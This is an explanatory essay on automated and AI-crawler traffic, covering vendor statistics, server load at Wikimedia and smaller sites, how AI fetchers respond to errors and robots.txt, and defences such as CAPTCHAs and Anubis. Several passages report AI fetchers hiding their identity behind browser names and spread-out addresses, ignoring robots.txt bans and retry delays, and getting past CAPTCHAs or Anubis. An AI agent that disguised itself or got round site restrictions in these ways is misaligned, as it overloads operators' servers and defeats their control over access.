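Prince's claim conflicts with Cloudflare's own data, which had bots making 56.5% of page requests for all of 2025. This may have been hard to see because Cloudflare's figures separated AI bots from other bots. According to Search Engine Journal, people made 47% of page requests on 2 December 2025 and non-AI bots made 44%, so people were the largest single group even though bots together made 53%.

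Much older counts also had bots above half in most years. Incapsula, a website-protection service owned by Imperva, counted visits to its customers' sites. Imperva's *Bot traffic is up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013) reported a rise from 51% in 2012. Its *2014 Bot Traffic Report* (2014) put the share at 56%, and its *2015 Bot Traffic Report* (2015) put it at 48.5%. In its *Bot Traffic Report 2016*, bots were the majority again.

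Distil published a separate series, the Bad Bot Report, which Imperva continued after it bought the company in 2019.

| Year | Incapsula | Distil, later Imperva and Thales |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 51% | – |
| 2013 | 61.5% | 45.2% |
| 2014 | 56% | 59.1% |
| 2015 | 48.5% | 46% |
| 2016 | 51.8% | 39% |
| 2024 | – | 51% |
| 2025 | – | 53% |

"For the first time in a decade" is accurate for the right-hand column, where bots last had a majority in 2014. But in Imperva's other series, bots had a majority in 2016. The two series were 16 percentage points apart in 2013, and the next year one fell while the other rose. Since two companies' figures can differ by that much, a difference of one or two points around the halfway mark means very little.

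Some of the disagreement comes from which traffic and sites the companies counted. Distil left out large DDoS attacks and, in 2014, its biggest customer, because that customer alone would have distorted the result. Incapsula's reports covered only sites with at least ten human visitors a day until 2016, when it switched to 100,000 randomly chosen sites, including some that hardly anyone visited. Imperva attributed the rise that year to good bots, but the change in the sample may explain some of it.

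Definitions matter at least as much. Incapsula's 2016 bot total included "feed fetchers", which bring web pages into apps for people to read. The largest served Facebook's mobile app. Feed fetchers made up 12.2% of all traffic, and if Incapsula had counted them as human activity, the bots' share would have been under 40%. AI search agents now raise the same problem, since they also fetch pages to answer people's questions.

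The evidence that bots' share of traffic is rising is stronger than the evidence that it passed half in any particular year. In the series that Thales now publishes, people's share of traffic fell every year from 2019 to 2025, from 63% to 47%. HUMAN found that automated traffic grew by 23.5% in 2025 and human traffic by 3.1%. If bots made up half of the traffic HUMAN measured after that growth, their share a year earlier was about 45.5%.

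Cloudflare's figures are less steady. Human traffic started 2025 seven percentage points behind non-AI bot traffic and was three points ahead by December. The human share therefore grew that year, even though HUMAN found that bot traffic was growing much faster than human traffic. The human share has since fallen. *How bot traffic changed by 2026* reports a drop of almost nine points from December, but the drop from the 2025 average is 5.4 points.

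### "Bad" bots and fast-growing agents

Nearly all of these companies sell protection against bots, so they benefit when bots look numerous and dangerous. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) presents tools for controlling bots and charging them for access alongside its statement that most traffic is now automated. This incentive doesn't make the counts false, and Incapsula reported a human majority in 2015 even though that was against its commercial interest. But the incentive is a good reason to be careful with labels that the companies define themselves.

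Whether a bot counts as "bad" depends on who is defining the term. Thales includes programs that extract data, such as scrapers, as well as those that commit fraud or disrupt services. A shop may well regard a program that copies its prices as bad, while customers who use the resulting price comparison would disagree. Thales classifies about three quarters of the bots in its count as bad. By HUMAN's definitions, the split is close to even, with rates of benign and malicious automation only half a percentage point apart.

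The gap is wider for the traffic that companies stop. Cloudflare (2025) blocked or otherwise acted on 6% of the traffic crossing its network that year, including traffic that its customers had chosen to refuse, whereas Thales classed 40% of traffic as bad. The two companies have different customers and may use different units, and some site owners let bad bots through, but Thales's 40% is still not a measure of how much web traffic does serious damage.

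Growth rates can mislead even when nobody disputes the label. HUMAN reported that traffic from AI agents, which click, fill in forms and buy things for their users, grew by 7,851% in 2025. HUMAN itself says that the growth started from "a very low base". By December, agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. Training crawlers grew by a less dramatic 136% between January and December, but HUMAN's figures imply that this added about 25 times as much traffic as all the agents were producing at the end of the year. (HUMAN's chief told MediaPost that agents were about 2% of the online traffic the company observes, which looks like the 1.7% with its total missing.)

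The same caution applies to Akamai's numbers. AI bot activity on its network rose by 300% in a year, but AI bots were still about 1% of all bots. On Cloudflare's network, they made about 7% of bots' page requests in 2025. Neither share includes AI scrapers that successfully hide what they are.

### From the whole web to one site

Bots probably request at least half of all web pages on the large protected networks, and their share has probably grown over several years. A site's owner can't infer much from that, because the share varies widely from site to site. In Thales's data, people made up 73% of traffic to gambling sites and only 16% of traffic to entertainment and arts sites. Thales considers most of the bots on entertainment and arts sites good.

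Bots also make up a larger share of visits on less popular sites, because many crawlers visit at a fixed rate regardless of how many people read a site. On the least visited sites in Incapsula's 2016 sample, those with ten or fewer human visitors a day, bots made 93.3% of visits. For a site with ten human visitors, that is about 140 bot visits a day, which almost any server can handle. PatronView's bot share was similar, at over 99%, in the summer week when its server delivered more than 180,000 pages a day, but its owner had to worry about the server running out of capacity.

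## Why do AI crawlers and search agents overload websites?

Crawlers follow every link they find, including links to pages that nobody has opened for years. Caches rarely hold copies of such pages, so the origin server has to build most of them from scratch.

### Pages that caches can't serve

A cache has limited room, so it usually has to delete an old page to store a new one. Caches tend to delete pages that nobody has requested recently, which works well when the visitors are people. A crawler fills the cache with pages that nobody else wants, displacing some that readers would soon have requested. Those readers' requests then go to the origin server along with the crawler's own.

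*Beyond Bot Labels* (2026) looks for this effect in the logs of online shops. A crawler can seem harmless because the cache already holds most of the pages it requests, yet still displace pages that shoppers want later. Other crawlers may help keep popular pages in the cache by requesting them repeatedly.

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that measured how much AI traffic harms a cache. The miss rate, which is the share of requests for which the cache had no copy, doubled when AI traffic reached 25% of requests and tripled when all the traffic came from AI. If the bots come on top of a site's existing readers, total requests have to rise by a third for bots to make up a quarter of them. With the miss rate doubled as well, the origin server has to build about 2.7 times as many pages.

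Some sites also generate far more pages than anyone wrote. Suppose a software project has 1,000 files and its programmers have changed it 10,000 times. A code-hosting site can show every file as it stood after every change, which makes up to 10 million pages, and it may have more pages that compare versions or show who wrote each line. A programmer can download the project's whole history with one command, but a crawler that only follows links requests the pages one at a time.

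Library catalogues have a similar problem with search results. If a catalogue has five filters with ten options each, and a reader can leave any filter blank, the catalogue can produce 161,051 different lists of results. Each list has its own link, and the server has to search the database to build the list.

### Wikimedia's most expensive traffic

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has two core data centres in the United States and five smaller sites around the world that keep copies of pages close to readers. According to a talk about its servers, *Running Wikipedia on bare metal*, it serves about 25 billion page views a month from just over 2,200 machines.

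Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic, the requests that reach the core data centres. They noticed the problem while moving some systems, when they found that only a fraction of these requests came from software that ran the pages' scripts as a browser would. This test misses bots that control a real browser, so the true share could be higher.

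If both percentages describe the same traffic, a page view by a bot was about 3.4 times as likely to be resource-intensive as one by a person. Removing the bots would have cut Wikimedia's page views by about a third and the work of its core data centres by about two thirds.

The bandwidth Wikimedia used for multimedia grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, largely because programs were collecting pictures to train AI from Wikimedia Commons, its library of 144 million files. The extra traffic was not enough to cause trouble on an ordinary day. But when former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, which doubled Wikimedia's normal traffic. A few of its internet connections filled up for about an hour, and some readers had to wait for pages to load.

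Wikimedia's engineers thought the network should have been able to handle the surge in traffic. A link that normally runs at 40% of its capacity can carry twice its usual traffic. If bots raise the normal level by half, to 60%, doubling it would take 120% of capacity. The bots' traffic therefore mattered most on a day when unusually many people were using Wikimedia's sites.

A team member at *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, replied that the Foundation was partly to blame. The Foundation offers Wikipedia's text as a bulk download, which is much easier on its servers than millions of page requests, but it had offered no public bulk download of Commons files for over a decade. Its bot policy limits media downloads to 25 megabits per second. If the files average three megabytes, copying all 144 million at that speed would take more than four years, so a company that wanted the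 whole collection had no practical way to get it without breaking that policy.

Mueller answered that bots also scrape text that the Foundation offers in bulk. Bots scrape the whole web, so their operators probably want one tool that works on every site. That is a good reason to doubt that a bulk download of Commons would solve the problem, though it would at least help those who want to follow the rules.

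A company may keep crawling a site after it has a copy of the data. Petrillo and Müller write in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that several teams at one large company may take the same data, and that the company doesn't always know how much its own bots crawl. New AI companies also start their own collections, often without understanding what the crawling costs Wikimedia.

In a 2026 bulletin, the Wikimedia Foundation said it was detecting and blocking billions of bot requests that broke its policy. That October, it said that AI agents operated by OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to its public interfaces and crawled millions of pages, mostly on Commons and on Wikidata, its free database of facts. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) adds that the agents also sent hundreds of thousands of questions to the Wikidata Query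 Service, which lets people search the database.

A database query takes a server much more work than a page view, so a few hundred thousand queries can strain even an organisation with 25 billion page views a month. A user might ask for every painter who was born in Vienna before 1900 and died in Paris, and the server has to search the database for the answer. Few people ask exactly the same question, so caching helps little.

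When the service partly failed in May 2026, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Wikimedia says only that the agents' traffic may have contributed. The old data may have misled users for longer than the timeouts disrupted them, because an outdated answer comes with no error message.

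### Reports from smaller sites

Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) says that many open-source software projects, such as the code-hosting service SourceHut, are struggling with aggressive AI crawlers. Such projects can't easily sue the companies responsible the way some large publishers have.

The Haskell Foundation (2026), which supports the Haskell programming language, found that its largest source of outgoing traffic at one point was a set of bot requests that "seemed designed to bust caching". Its engineer assumed stupidity rather than malice, and a very simple change reduced the traffic. A bot can defeat a cache by accident if it adds a meaningless tag to each link, because many caches treat every variation of a link as a new page.

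Libraries and museums have similar complaints. New York University's Engelberg Center published a survey of 43 people who run online collections, and 39 of them had seen a recent rise in traffic. Twenty-seven blamed bots collecting AI training data, and seven more thought bots might be contributing. According to the report, people with bot trouble were more likely to answer, so 39 out of 43 is probably well above the rate among all collections.

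In one summer week of 2026, PatronView delivered about 214 full pages for every page view in its owner's visitor statistics. Some people block the scripts that such statistics rely on, but even if half of PatronView's readers did so, the site would still have delivered more than 100 pages for each human page view.

### Who sent the traffic?

These reports are good evidence of load, since operators can measure how many pages their servers built and when the servers slowed down. They are much weaker evidence of who caused it, because a bot can give a false name and send its requests through other people's home connections.

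Wikimedia misread its own traffic in 2025. Apparently human visits to Wikipedia rose sharply in May and June, with many of the extra visits coming from Brazil. heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human* reports that the Foundation then improved its bot detection, rechecked the figures and concluded that much of the increase came from bots imitating people. Wikimedia has its own traffic analysts, so a museum with one part-time web manager could certainly make the same mistake.

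Operators may also blame the best-known companies for other companies' bots. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) examined 40 days of visits to 36 websites at their university. Two crawlers produced 31% of the visits: YisouSpider, which serves a Chinese search engine, and Apple's Applebot. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot together produced 0.25%. These figures count bots by their declared names, so they leave out any disguised scrapers the same companies may have run. Still, they are a reason not to assume that an unexplained flood of traffic comes from a famous AI lab.

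### One question, followed to the server

Chen and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by generating the traffic themselves. They set up two websites, put test pages on them and asked AI services questions about the pages. Each web address contained a tag for the service they were asking, so they could attribute a request to OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI even if it carried a false name. Each page also contained secret codes that the service could report only if it had read the page. One site was behind Cloudflare and the other connected directly to the internet, and the main results were the same on both.

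The tests ran from September to November 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's page-fetching programs used their real names and typically sent one request per question. xAI's used the names of ordinary browsers and sent a median of six requests per question, several at the same time.

xAI's requests also came from many more places. The researchers counted 7,774 addresses behind 8,286 requests, spread over about 1,260 networks, whereas OpenAI used one network and Anthropic two. They checked 100 of xAI's requests by hand and traced 62 to internet or phone providers and 38 to hosting companies. This is the sort of pattern that residential proxies produce. It doesn't prove that xAI used them, because many internet providers also rent out servers. But a website's owner would have had almost no chance of recognising these requests as xAI's, and a limit on requests per address wouldn't have stopped them.

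The researchers also tested what the fetchers do when a server is in trouble. A busy server can return an error with a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait. The table shows how many requests reached the test sites for each question.

| Server's response | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal page (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| "Service unavailable, wait ten seconds" | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7 |
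| "Too many requests, wait ten seconds" | 1 | 1 | 5–7 |
| "Page not found" | 1 | 1 | 4–7 |
| Endless chain of redirects | 2 | 10 | 57–77 |

No service waited ten seconds and then tried again. OpenAI retried the "unavailable" page too early, sending the server three or four requests instead of one. Retries like these can keep an overloaded server down after the original surge has ended. Anthropic's fetcher did not retry, which puts the least load on the server but leaves the user without an answer from the page. xAI's fetcher sent its usual batch of requests regardless of the server's response.

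Long pages add to the waste. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page, but its fetcher downloaded the whole page every time. At six requests per question, a site with a two-megabyte page would send 12 megabytes for an answer that used half a megabyte.

The test sites were new and held only artificial pages, and the services may treat established sites differently. Each question also named the page to read, so the service didn't have to search for pages first, as it does when a person asks an open question. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Sayyid-Ali and colleagues in which one question to ChatGPT or Claude could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. One request per question is therefore close to the minimum.

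### When a service reuses a page

An AI service can reduce the load on a website by keeping a copy of a page and using it to answer other people's questions. In the tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all did this, even when the questions came from different customers. OpenAI kept its copies for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI could keep theirs for a day or more.

The saving depends on how often people ask about a page. If they ask q questions an hour and the service keeps each copy for T hours, it fetches the page once, answers from the copy for T hours and then waits an average of 1/q hours for the next question. That gives

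fetches per hour = q/(1 + q·T)

For a page that attracts 100 questions an hour, keeping a copy for 30 minutes reduces fetches from 100 an hour to about two. For a page that attracts one question a day, it saves only about 2% of fetches, because the copy has nearly always expired before the next question. Keeping the copy for a full day would save half.

Reuse therefore helps most with popular pages, which a site's own cache can already serve with little work. It helps less with obscure pages, which people also ask AI services about. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied the logs of their own site, Glasp, which has separate pages for many YouTube videos. Of the pages that ChatGPT fetched for its users, 57.8% had received no visit from Google's or Microsoft's main search crawler in the previous four weeks. Glasp is an unusual site, but the result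 suggests agents acting for people can reach rarely visited pages much as crawlers do.

Consumer apps were less consistent. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat always reused a page they had fetched when a second person asked about it. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI always fetched it again, so a link that thousands of their users ask about could produce thousands of requests.

Reusing stored copies of pages also makes answers out of date. A site can limit how long others may keep a copy of a page by attaching an instruction called Cache-Control, but the services mostly ignored it. During the study, Anthropic started to obey the strictest setting, "no-store", on the test sites. From then on it fetched those pages again for every question, which increased the load on the publisher's server.

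Answers can often be kept fresh without so much extra load on a site. A fetcher that already has a copy of a page can request a new one on the condition that the page has changed. If it hasn't, the server sends a reply of only a few bytes. Browsers have made these requests for decades. Chen and colleagues' test sites supported them, but none of the three services' main fetchers used them, and each downloaded the whole page every time.

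Some services also cache errors. After a page returned an error, the researchers repaired it, but Anthropic's service didn't request it again for as long as they watched, up to about 11 hours. This protects a struggling server from repeated requests, but a short outage can keep a page out of Claude's answers for hours.

### Do bots obey robots.txt?

Site owners can use robots.txt to ask bots to stay away. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic each use separate crawler names for collecting training data, building a search index and fetching a page for a user. A site can therefore refuse training crawlers and still appear in AI search results.

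In early 2025, Kim and colleagues tested whether bots obey robots.txt by changing the file on a busy university site every two weeks. They started with a version that allowed almost everything, then asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to stay within one part of the site, and finally to fetch nothing. They exempted eight bots, mostly search engine crawlers, from the bans. Average compliance fell from 62% with the delay to 31% with the partial ban and 26% with the full ban.

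| Bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, for users) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, search) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple, search) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome (unnamed operators) | 4% | 28% | 1% |

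The delay figures overstate how well some bots complied. Many already left 30 seconds between pages before the site introduced the rule. Any address that made only one request also counted as fully compliant, so a scraper that switched to a new address for every page would have scored 100%. The results for the full ban are more informative, because a bot scored 100% only if it requested nothing except robots.txt.

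*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports an independent test in which ByteDance's Bytespider was the only major AI data crawler that ignored robots.txt. Most of the fetchers that AI assistants use also ignored it. Both studies suggest that the best-known training crawlers obey a complete ban, but that site owners can't count on other bots to do so.

A crawler's treatment of robots.txt can also change. Kim and colleagues noted that OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT-User would respect the file, and the fetcher obeyed their full ban. By autumn 2026, OpenAI had written in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to this fetcher, and Chen and colleagues never saw it request the file. Their sites' robots.txt allowed every bot, so there was no ban for it to break, but a fetcher that doesn't read the file is unlikely to obey a ban in it.

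The evidence about xAI is less clear. The researchers could not tag requests for robots.txt, so they would not have recognised one that xAI sent under a browser's name. Anthropic's fetcher read the file and checked it again about once an hour.

Many site owners have never given AI bots any instructions. Of the 569 start-up companies' sites that Mehri and colleagues could assess, 467 didn't mention an AI crawler in robots.txt. These companies mostly want attention, and Mehri and colleagues sell a service that measures visibility in AI answers, so the sample is weak evidence about newspapers or archives. Other owners want to refuse AI crawlers but can't. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, 59% of whom had never heard of robots.txt. Of the eight hosting options that artists used most, only one let them edit the file directly.

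Even a crawler that obeys robots.txt may overload a site, because the official standard has no way to ask crawlers to slow down. The delay that Kim and colleagues tested is a popular unofficial addition. Obeying it can also make crawling very slow. At one page every 30 seconds, copying PatronView's 1.5 million profiles would take about 17 months.

### Is fetching a page for a user crawling?

OpenAI doesn't apply robots.txt to ChatGPT-User, on the grounds that a person starts each visit. Perplexity made a similar argument in its dispute with Cloudflare. A browser doesn't check robots.txt before opening a page, and neither does a screen reader that reads the page aloud to a blind user. The developers argue that if a person may read a page, the person's software may too. The official standard partly supports them because it sets rules for crawlers and doesn't mention fetches that a user requests.

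*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent acting for a person should have the same right of access as that person, and the same obligations. The agent would therefore have to identify itself, and sites could limit how fast it makes requests.

Chen and colleagues' results only partly fit this comparison with a browser. A browser shows a page to one person and doesn't use its copy to answer other people's questions later. A person also can't open 40 pages in a few seconds. Anthropic follows robots.txt when fetching pages for users as well as when crawling, so doing so is clearly practical, although Claude's users presumably lose access to some pages.

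I think the developers have a good case that their agents are allowed to read pages, at least those open to everyone, but that permission doesn't determine how much load the agents may create. An agent could have the right to read a page and still be obliged to wait when the server signals it to. Bandara and colleagues' two conditions would deal with much of the problem, and the fetcher that sent the most requests in Chen and colleagues' tests met neither.

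### The bargain with search engines

Website owners have tolerated crawlers for decades because search engines send them visitors, who may see advertisements, buy something or subscribe. Wikipedia has no advertisements, but it relies on its readers for future volunteers and donors. Search engines also have a reason to avoid overloading sites, because a link to a crashed site is useless to their users. A company that collects training data has less reason to avoid this, since it can use its copy whether or not the site survives.

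Cloudflare measures this exchange by dividing the number of pages a company's bots crawl by the number of visitors the company sends back. In mid-2025, Anthropic's ratio was 73,000 to 1, according to Bandara and colleagues. If that average had applied to PatronView, crawling all 1.5 million profiles would have brought the site about 20 visitors.

The ratio is well over a year old, and it exaggerates the imbalance somewhat. Some apps don't tell a site where a visitor came from, so the ratio can miss visitors they send. It also counts training crawlers, which aren't meant to send visitors to sites, so a company that trains large models but has a small search service will have an especially lopsided ratio. And it doesn't measure load, because it counts a page served from the cache the same as one the origin server had to build.

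AI search weakens the exchange even when it includes links. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked a link inside it only 1% of the time. They may still have clicked an ordinary search result, so this doesn't mean sites lost 99% of their visitors. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's summaries reduced the number of visitors it sends to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure.

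The 5% loss is far smaller than the 70% to 80% declines that Bandara and colleagues say some publishers report. Wikipedia may be a special case, and publishers can lose readers for other reasons, so neither figure can safely be applied to the whole web. AI services do send some people to websites. On Glasp, pages with an article received roughly twice as many visits from AI assistants as pages without one, which suggests that useful content still attracts some visitors.

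But the bargain can fail even when a site loses few visitors. Wikimedia's costs rose because bots requested more, whatever happened to its readership. If a site gets 5% fewer visitors while its server builds 2.7 times as many pages, the server does nearly three times as much work per visitor, and the AI company that caused the extra work doesn't pay for it.

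## What can websites do about scrapers, and who else gets blocked?

Site owners can avoid much of this work without blocking anyone. EFF advises operators to start with a cache, then replace pages built from a database on each request with static pages, which the server only reads from disk. If PatronView's 1.5 million profiles averaged 50 kilobytes each, static copies would take up 75 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

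Search results are harder, because nobody can prepare a page for every possible search. In OSNews' *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies*, an archive's operator describes giving crawlers a complete list of the archive's pages and using robots.txt to ban them from its search pages. The crawlers kept requesting the search pages. An owner in that position has to start blocking visitors.

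### Blocking addresses, networks and countries

A rate limit applies to each address separately, so scrapers use more addresses. In August 2026 Magnus Viernickel, who looks after the code-hosting site of the Haskell programming language, found 1.4 million addresses in about one day's logs, all using the same bot's name. If the site had limited each address to one page a minute, they could still have requested two billion pages that day.

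Some website owners block groups of IP addresses. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes a tool for this, built for a charity in Ithaca, New York, that publishes measurements of local water quality. The charity gives its data away and mainly wanted its site to stay usable, but bots made up an estimated 80% to 95% of its traffic and slowed the site for people. Grouping helps because if 200 neighbouring addresses make two requests each, no single address stands out, but the 400 requests from their network do.

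Other owners block whole countries. A team at the Fedora software project blocked all traffic from Brazil after other measures failed, according to Slashdot's March 2025 summary of an Ars Technica report. PatronView's audience is American, so it lost few readers through its country blocks. Fedora has users and volunteers all over the world, so its block probably shut out many people with a real reason to visit.

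Neither method would have helped Haskell much, since the 1.4 million addresses sending it requests were spread over 225 countries and territories. About 21,000 of them belonged to SpaceX, which Viernickel took to be attacking the site. But SpaceX sells home internet through Starlink, so some or all of those requests may have passed through customers' connections. Blocking the addresses would cut those customers off from the site, whoever was responsible for the requests.

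### Can CAPTCHAs still tell people from programs?

AI models and paid solving services can now get past most CAPTCHAs. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites tests of seven solving services and six AI agents, and concludes that defences based on challenges are "broadly ineffective". *NGCaptcha* (2025) proposed pictures with optical illusions, because AI models still struggled with them, and predicted that this would work for a considerable time. The models have improved so quickly that this is now weak evidence that illusions still work. Designers also can't make the pictures much harder without people failing them too.

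Visitors solve only 0.24% of the CAPTCHAs on PatronView, a database of museum donors, probably because solving them takes some effort and money, and a scraper's operator has millions of easier sites to copy. A CAPTCHA can therefore protect such a site long after AI has learned to solve it. A shop selling concert tickets can't rely on this, because getting in is worth much more to an attacker.

CAPTCHAs are worst for people with disabilities. A blind visitor can't solve a picture puzzle, and a screen reader can't describe the pictures without giving away the answer. Many sites offer a sound recording instead, but programs have been able to solve those for years, and deafblind visitors can't use either version.

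### Proof of work, from email postage to Anubis

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed proof of work as a kind of postage for email, after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. The sender's computer would solve a puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time. The puzzle might take ten seconds to solve, but the recipient's computer could check the answer in a hundredth of a second. Friends could write without solving puzzles, and approved bulk senders could pay a fee instead.

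Adam Back independently invented a simpler version, Hashcash, in 1997. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random (Back 2002, *Hashcash*). The sender adds a counter to the text and keeps changing the counter until the hash starts with enough zeros. Finding a hash that starts with 16 binary zeros takes about 65,000 attempts on average, but checking the answer takes only one. Each extra zero doubles the average number of attempts the sender needs.

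Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), made two estimates of how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop spam. They first calculated when spamming would become unprofitable if running a computer cost a spammer a dollar a day. They then assumed that spammers would use a million hijacked computers and pay nothing.

| Aim | Messages per computer per day | Time per puzzle |
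|---|---|---|
| Make spam unprofitable at 0.005 cents a message | 20,000 | 4.3 seconds |
| Make spam unprofitable at 0.1 cents a message | 2,000 | 43 seconds |
| Cut spam to 1% of legitimate mail, despite hijacked computers | 250 | 346 seconds |

An average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so the hardest puzzle would have kept it busy for nearly six hours a day. Many people also send their mail in bursts. Using records from a large British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that the scheme could hold up as many as 13% of legitimate senders, and they concluded that requiring a puzzle for every message wouldn't work.

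Adam Back replied that Hashcash didn't have to be compulsory. He was using it to reduce false positives, so a message with a valid stamp was less likely to be marked as spam, and a message without one was treated as before. This avoids most of the harm to honest senders, but it doesn't force spammers to spend computing time on each message.

Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, applies the same idea to websites. It sits in front of a site and gives a puzzle to any visitor whose software claims to be a normal browser. Iaso explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that solving the puzzle gets the browser a token that lets it in for a week. People had downloaded Anubis nearly 200,000 times by mid-2025, according to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*.

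### Why a puzzle worth a few cents brings relief

Suppose a site required one second of computing for every page. Copying a million pages would take 278 processor-hours, which would cost about $8 at an assumed price of 3 cents an hour. A person whose old phone is a fifth as fast would wait five seconds for one page. At the wage used earlier for spam, that wait costs 3.5 cents, about 4,000 times what the scraper pays per page.

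The real cost to scrapers is even lower. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy timed Anubis's standard puzzle on a small cloud computer of the kind Google offers for free, and estimated in *Anubis* that it could get a week's access to 11,508 protected sites in about six minutes. At that speed, solving a new puzzle for each of a million pages would take less than nine hours and cost about 26 cents in computing.

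Back suggested making puzzles harder only when a server is busy, which would spare people the wait at other times. But whoever has the fastest processors would still solve the puzzles fastest, and AI companies have many fast processors. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) proposes puzzles that require reasoning, since reasoning presumably takes an AI agent more computation than hashing does.

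Still, Anubis has helped some sites. When the software project GNOME installed it, only about 3.2% of requests (2,690) got through, according to Slashdot, though some of the rest may have come from people who gave up or whose browsers failed. Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, reported that Anubis greatly reduced the load on servers under attack.

According to Iaso, most scrapers can't run the JavaScript that contains the puzzle. They fetch a page's text without running its programs, which takes much less computing power than running a full browser. Anubis therefore works mainly as a test for a modern browser, and the difficulty of the puzzle hardly matters.

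A scraper's operator can pass this test by switching to a real browser, but most won't bother while few sites use it. Brucker expected crawlers to start solving the puzzles once enough sites used them. Corbet, the editor of the Linux news site LWN, predicted the same, which was one reason he was not very tempted to install such a system. Anubis's documentation treats proof of work as a supplement to stronger checks, such as examining how a visitor's browser behaves, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026).

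The Haskell developers' experience suggests that the relief can last for months but isn't secure. The bots behind the 1.4 million addresses in August 2026 got past Anubis without solving its puzzle. They used the name of a bot that Anubis had a rule to block, but the rule had one letter in the wrong case. Once Viernickel noticed, the bots were easy to ban by name, and the load fell drastically. Scrapers that pretend to be ordinary browsers are given the puzzle. Viernickel wrote that the site still had those too, but the 1.4 million doesn't include them.

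### Two bots per reader

Even a very good filter can leave a site with more bot traffic than human traffic. PatronView had 214 bot page loads for every human one. At that ratio, a filter that stops 99% of bot loads still lets in about two for every human one. The filter would have to stop 99.5% to reduce that to about one, and 99.95% to reduce it to about one for every ten human loads.

If the owner only wants to keep the server running, the 99% filter is good enough, because it cuts the work from 215 pages per human view to 3.1. A stricter setting that stopped 99.9% of bots but also blocked 5% of people would only reduce the work further to 1.2 pages.

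A site owner who wants to prevent any copying has more reason to choose the stricter setting, but the looser one already slows copying a great deal. At PatronView's traffic levels, it would let through about 13,000 bot page views a week, so copying all 1.5 million profiles would take more than two years. The scraper could speed this up by sending more requests.

### Decoys and logins

Some sites feed crawlers decoys, which are easily produced, machine-made pages full of links to more decoys. Human visitors never see the links that lead to these pages, but a crawler that follows every link may spend a long time on them. Cloudflare has offered its customers a decoy system called AI Labyrinth since March 2025.

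How much a maze helps depends on whether the crawler fetches decoys instead of real pages or in addition to them. Suppose a crawler requests 100,000 real pages a day and each takes the server a tenth of a second, for a total of nearly three hours of work. If 90% of those requests go instead to decoys that take a thousandth of a second each, the work drops to 18 minutes. But if the crawler fetches the decoys and still fetches every real page, the server does slightly more work than before. Public evidence on which of these usually happens is limited.

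Some site owners trap scrapers in a maze of nonsense pages. A careful owner bans bots from the maze in robots.txt, so only bots that ignore the file enter it. But a badly hidden link may still lead screen reader users into the maze, and an archive may save the nonsense as if the site had published it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) examines a related practice, in which sites show AI agents different pages from the ones people see. Someone who relies on an agent may get a wrong answer without knowing why.

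Requiring a login is more effective because the site can limit each account, no matter how many addresses it uses. Simon Peyton Jones, one of Haskell's creators, suggested a compromise to Viernickel. Developers who log in would use one server, and everyone else would get a separate read-only copy, which might be slow. This would protect the developers' work without closing the site, but anonymous readers would share their copy with the bots.

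Bots can also try to log in or create accounts. On DataDome's customers' sites, AI tools requested login pages more than eight times as often in June 2026 as in January, according to Rijo. Some of these requests probably came from agents logging in for their users, which makes them harder to block.

Another Haskell developer thought the whole effort was a waste of skilled people's time and wanted to move to a commercial hosting service. That would make the project dependent on one more large company.

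### When the CDN blocks by default

Most site owners never change their settings, so a default can matter more than any new filter. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers unless a site's owner allowed them (Bandara and colleagues). On 15 September 2026, it changed the default for new sites to block training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertisements unless the owner opts out, according to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026). If a crawler has several purposes, Cloudflare applies the rule for the most restricted one.

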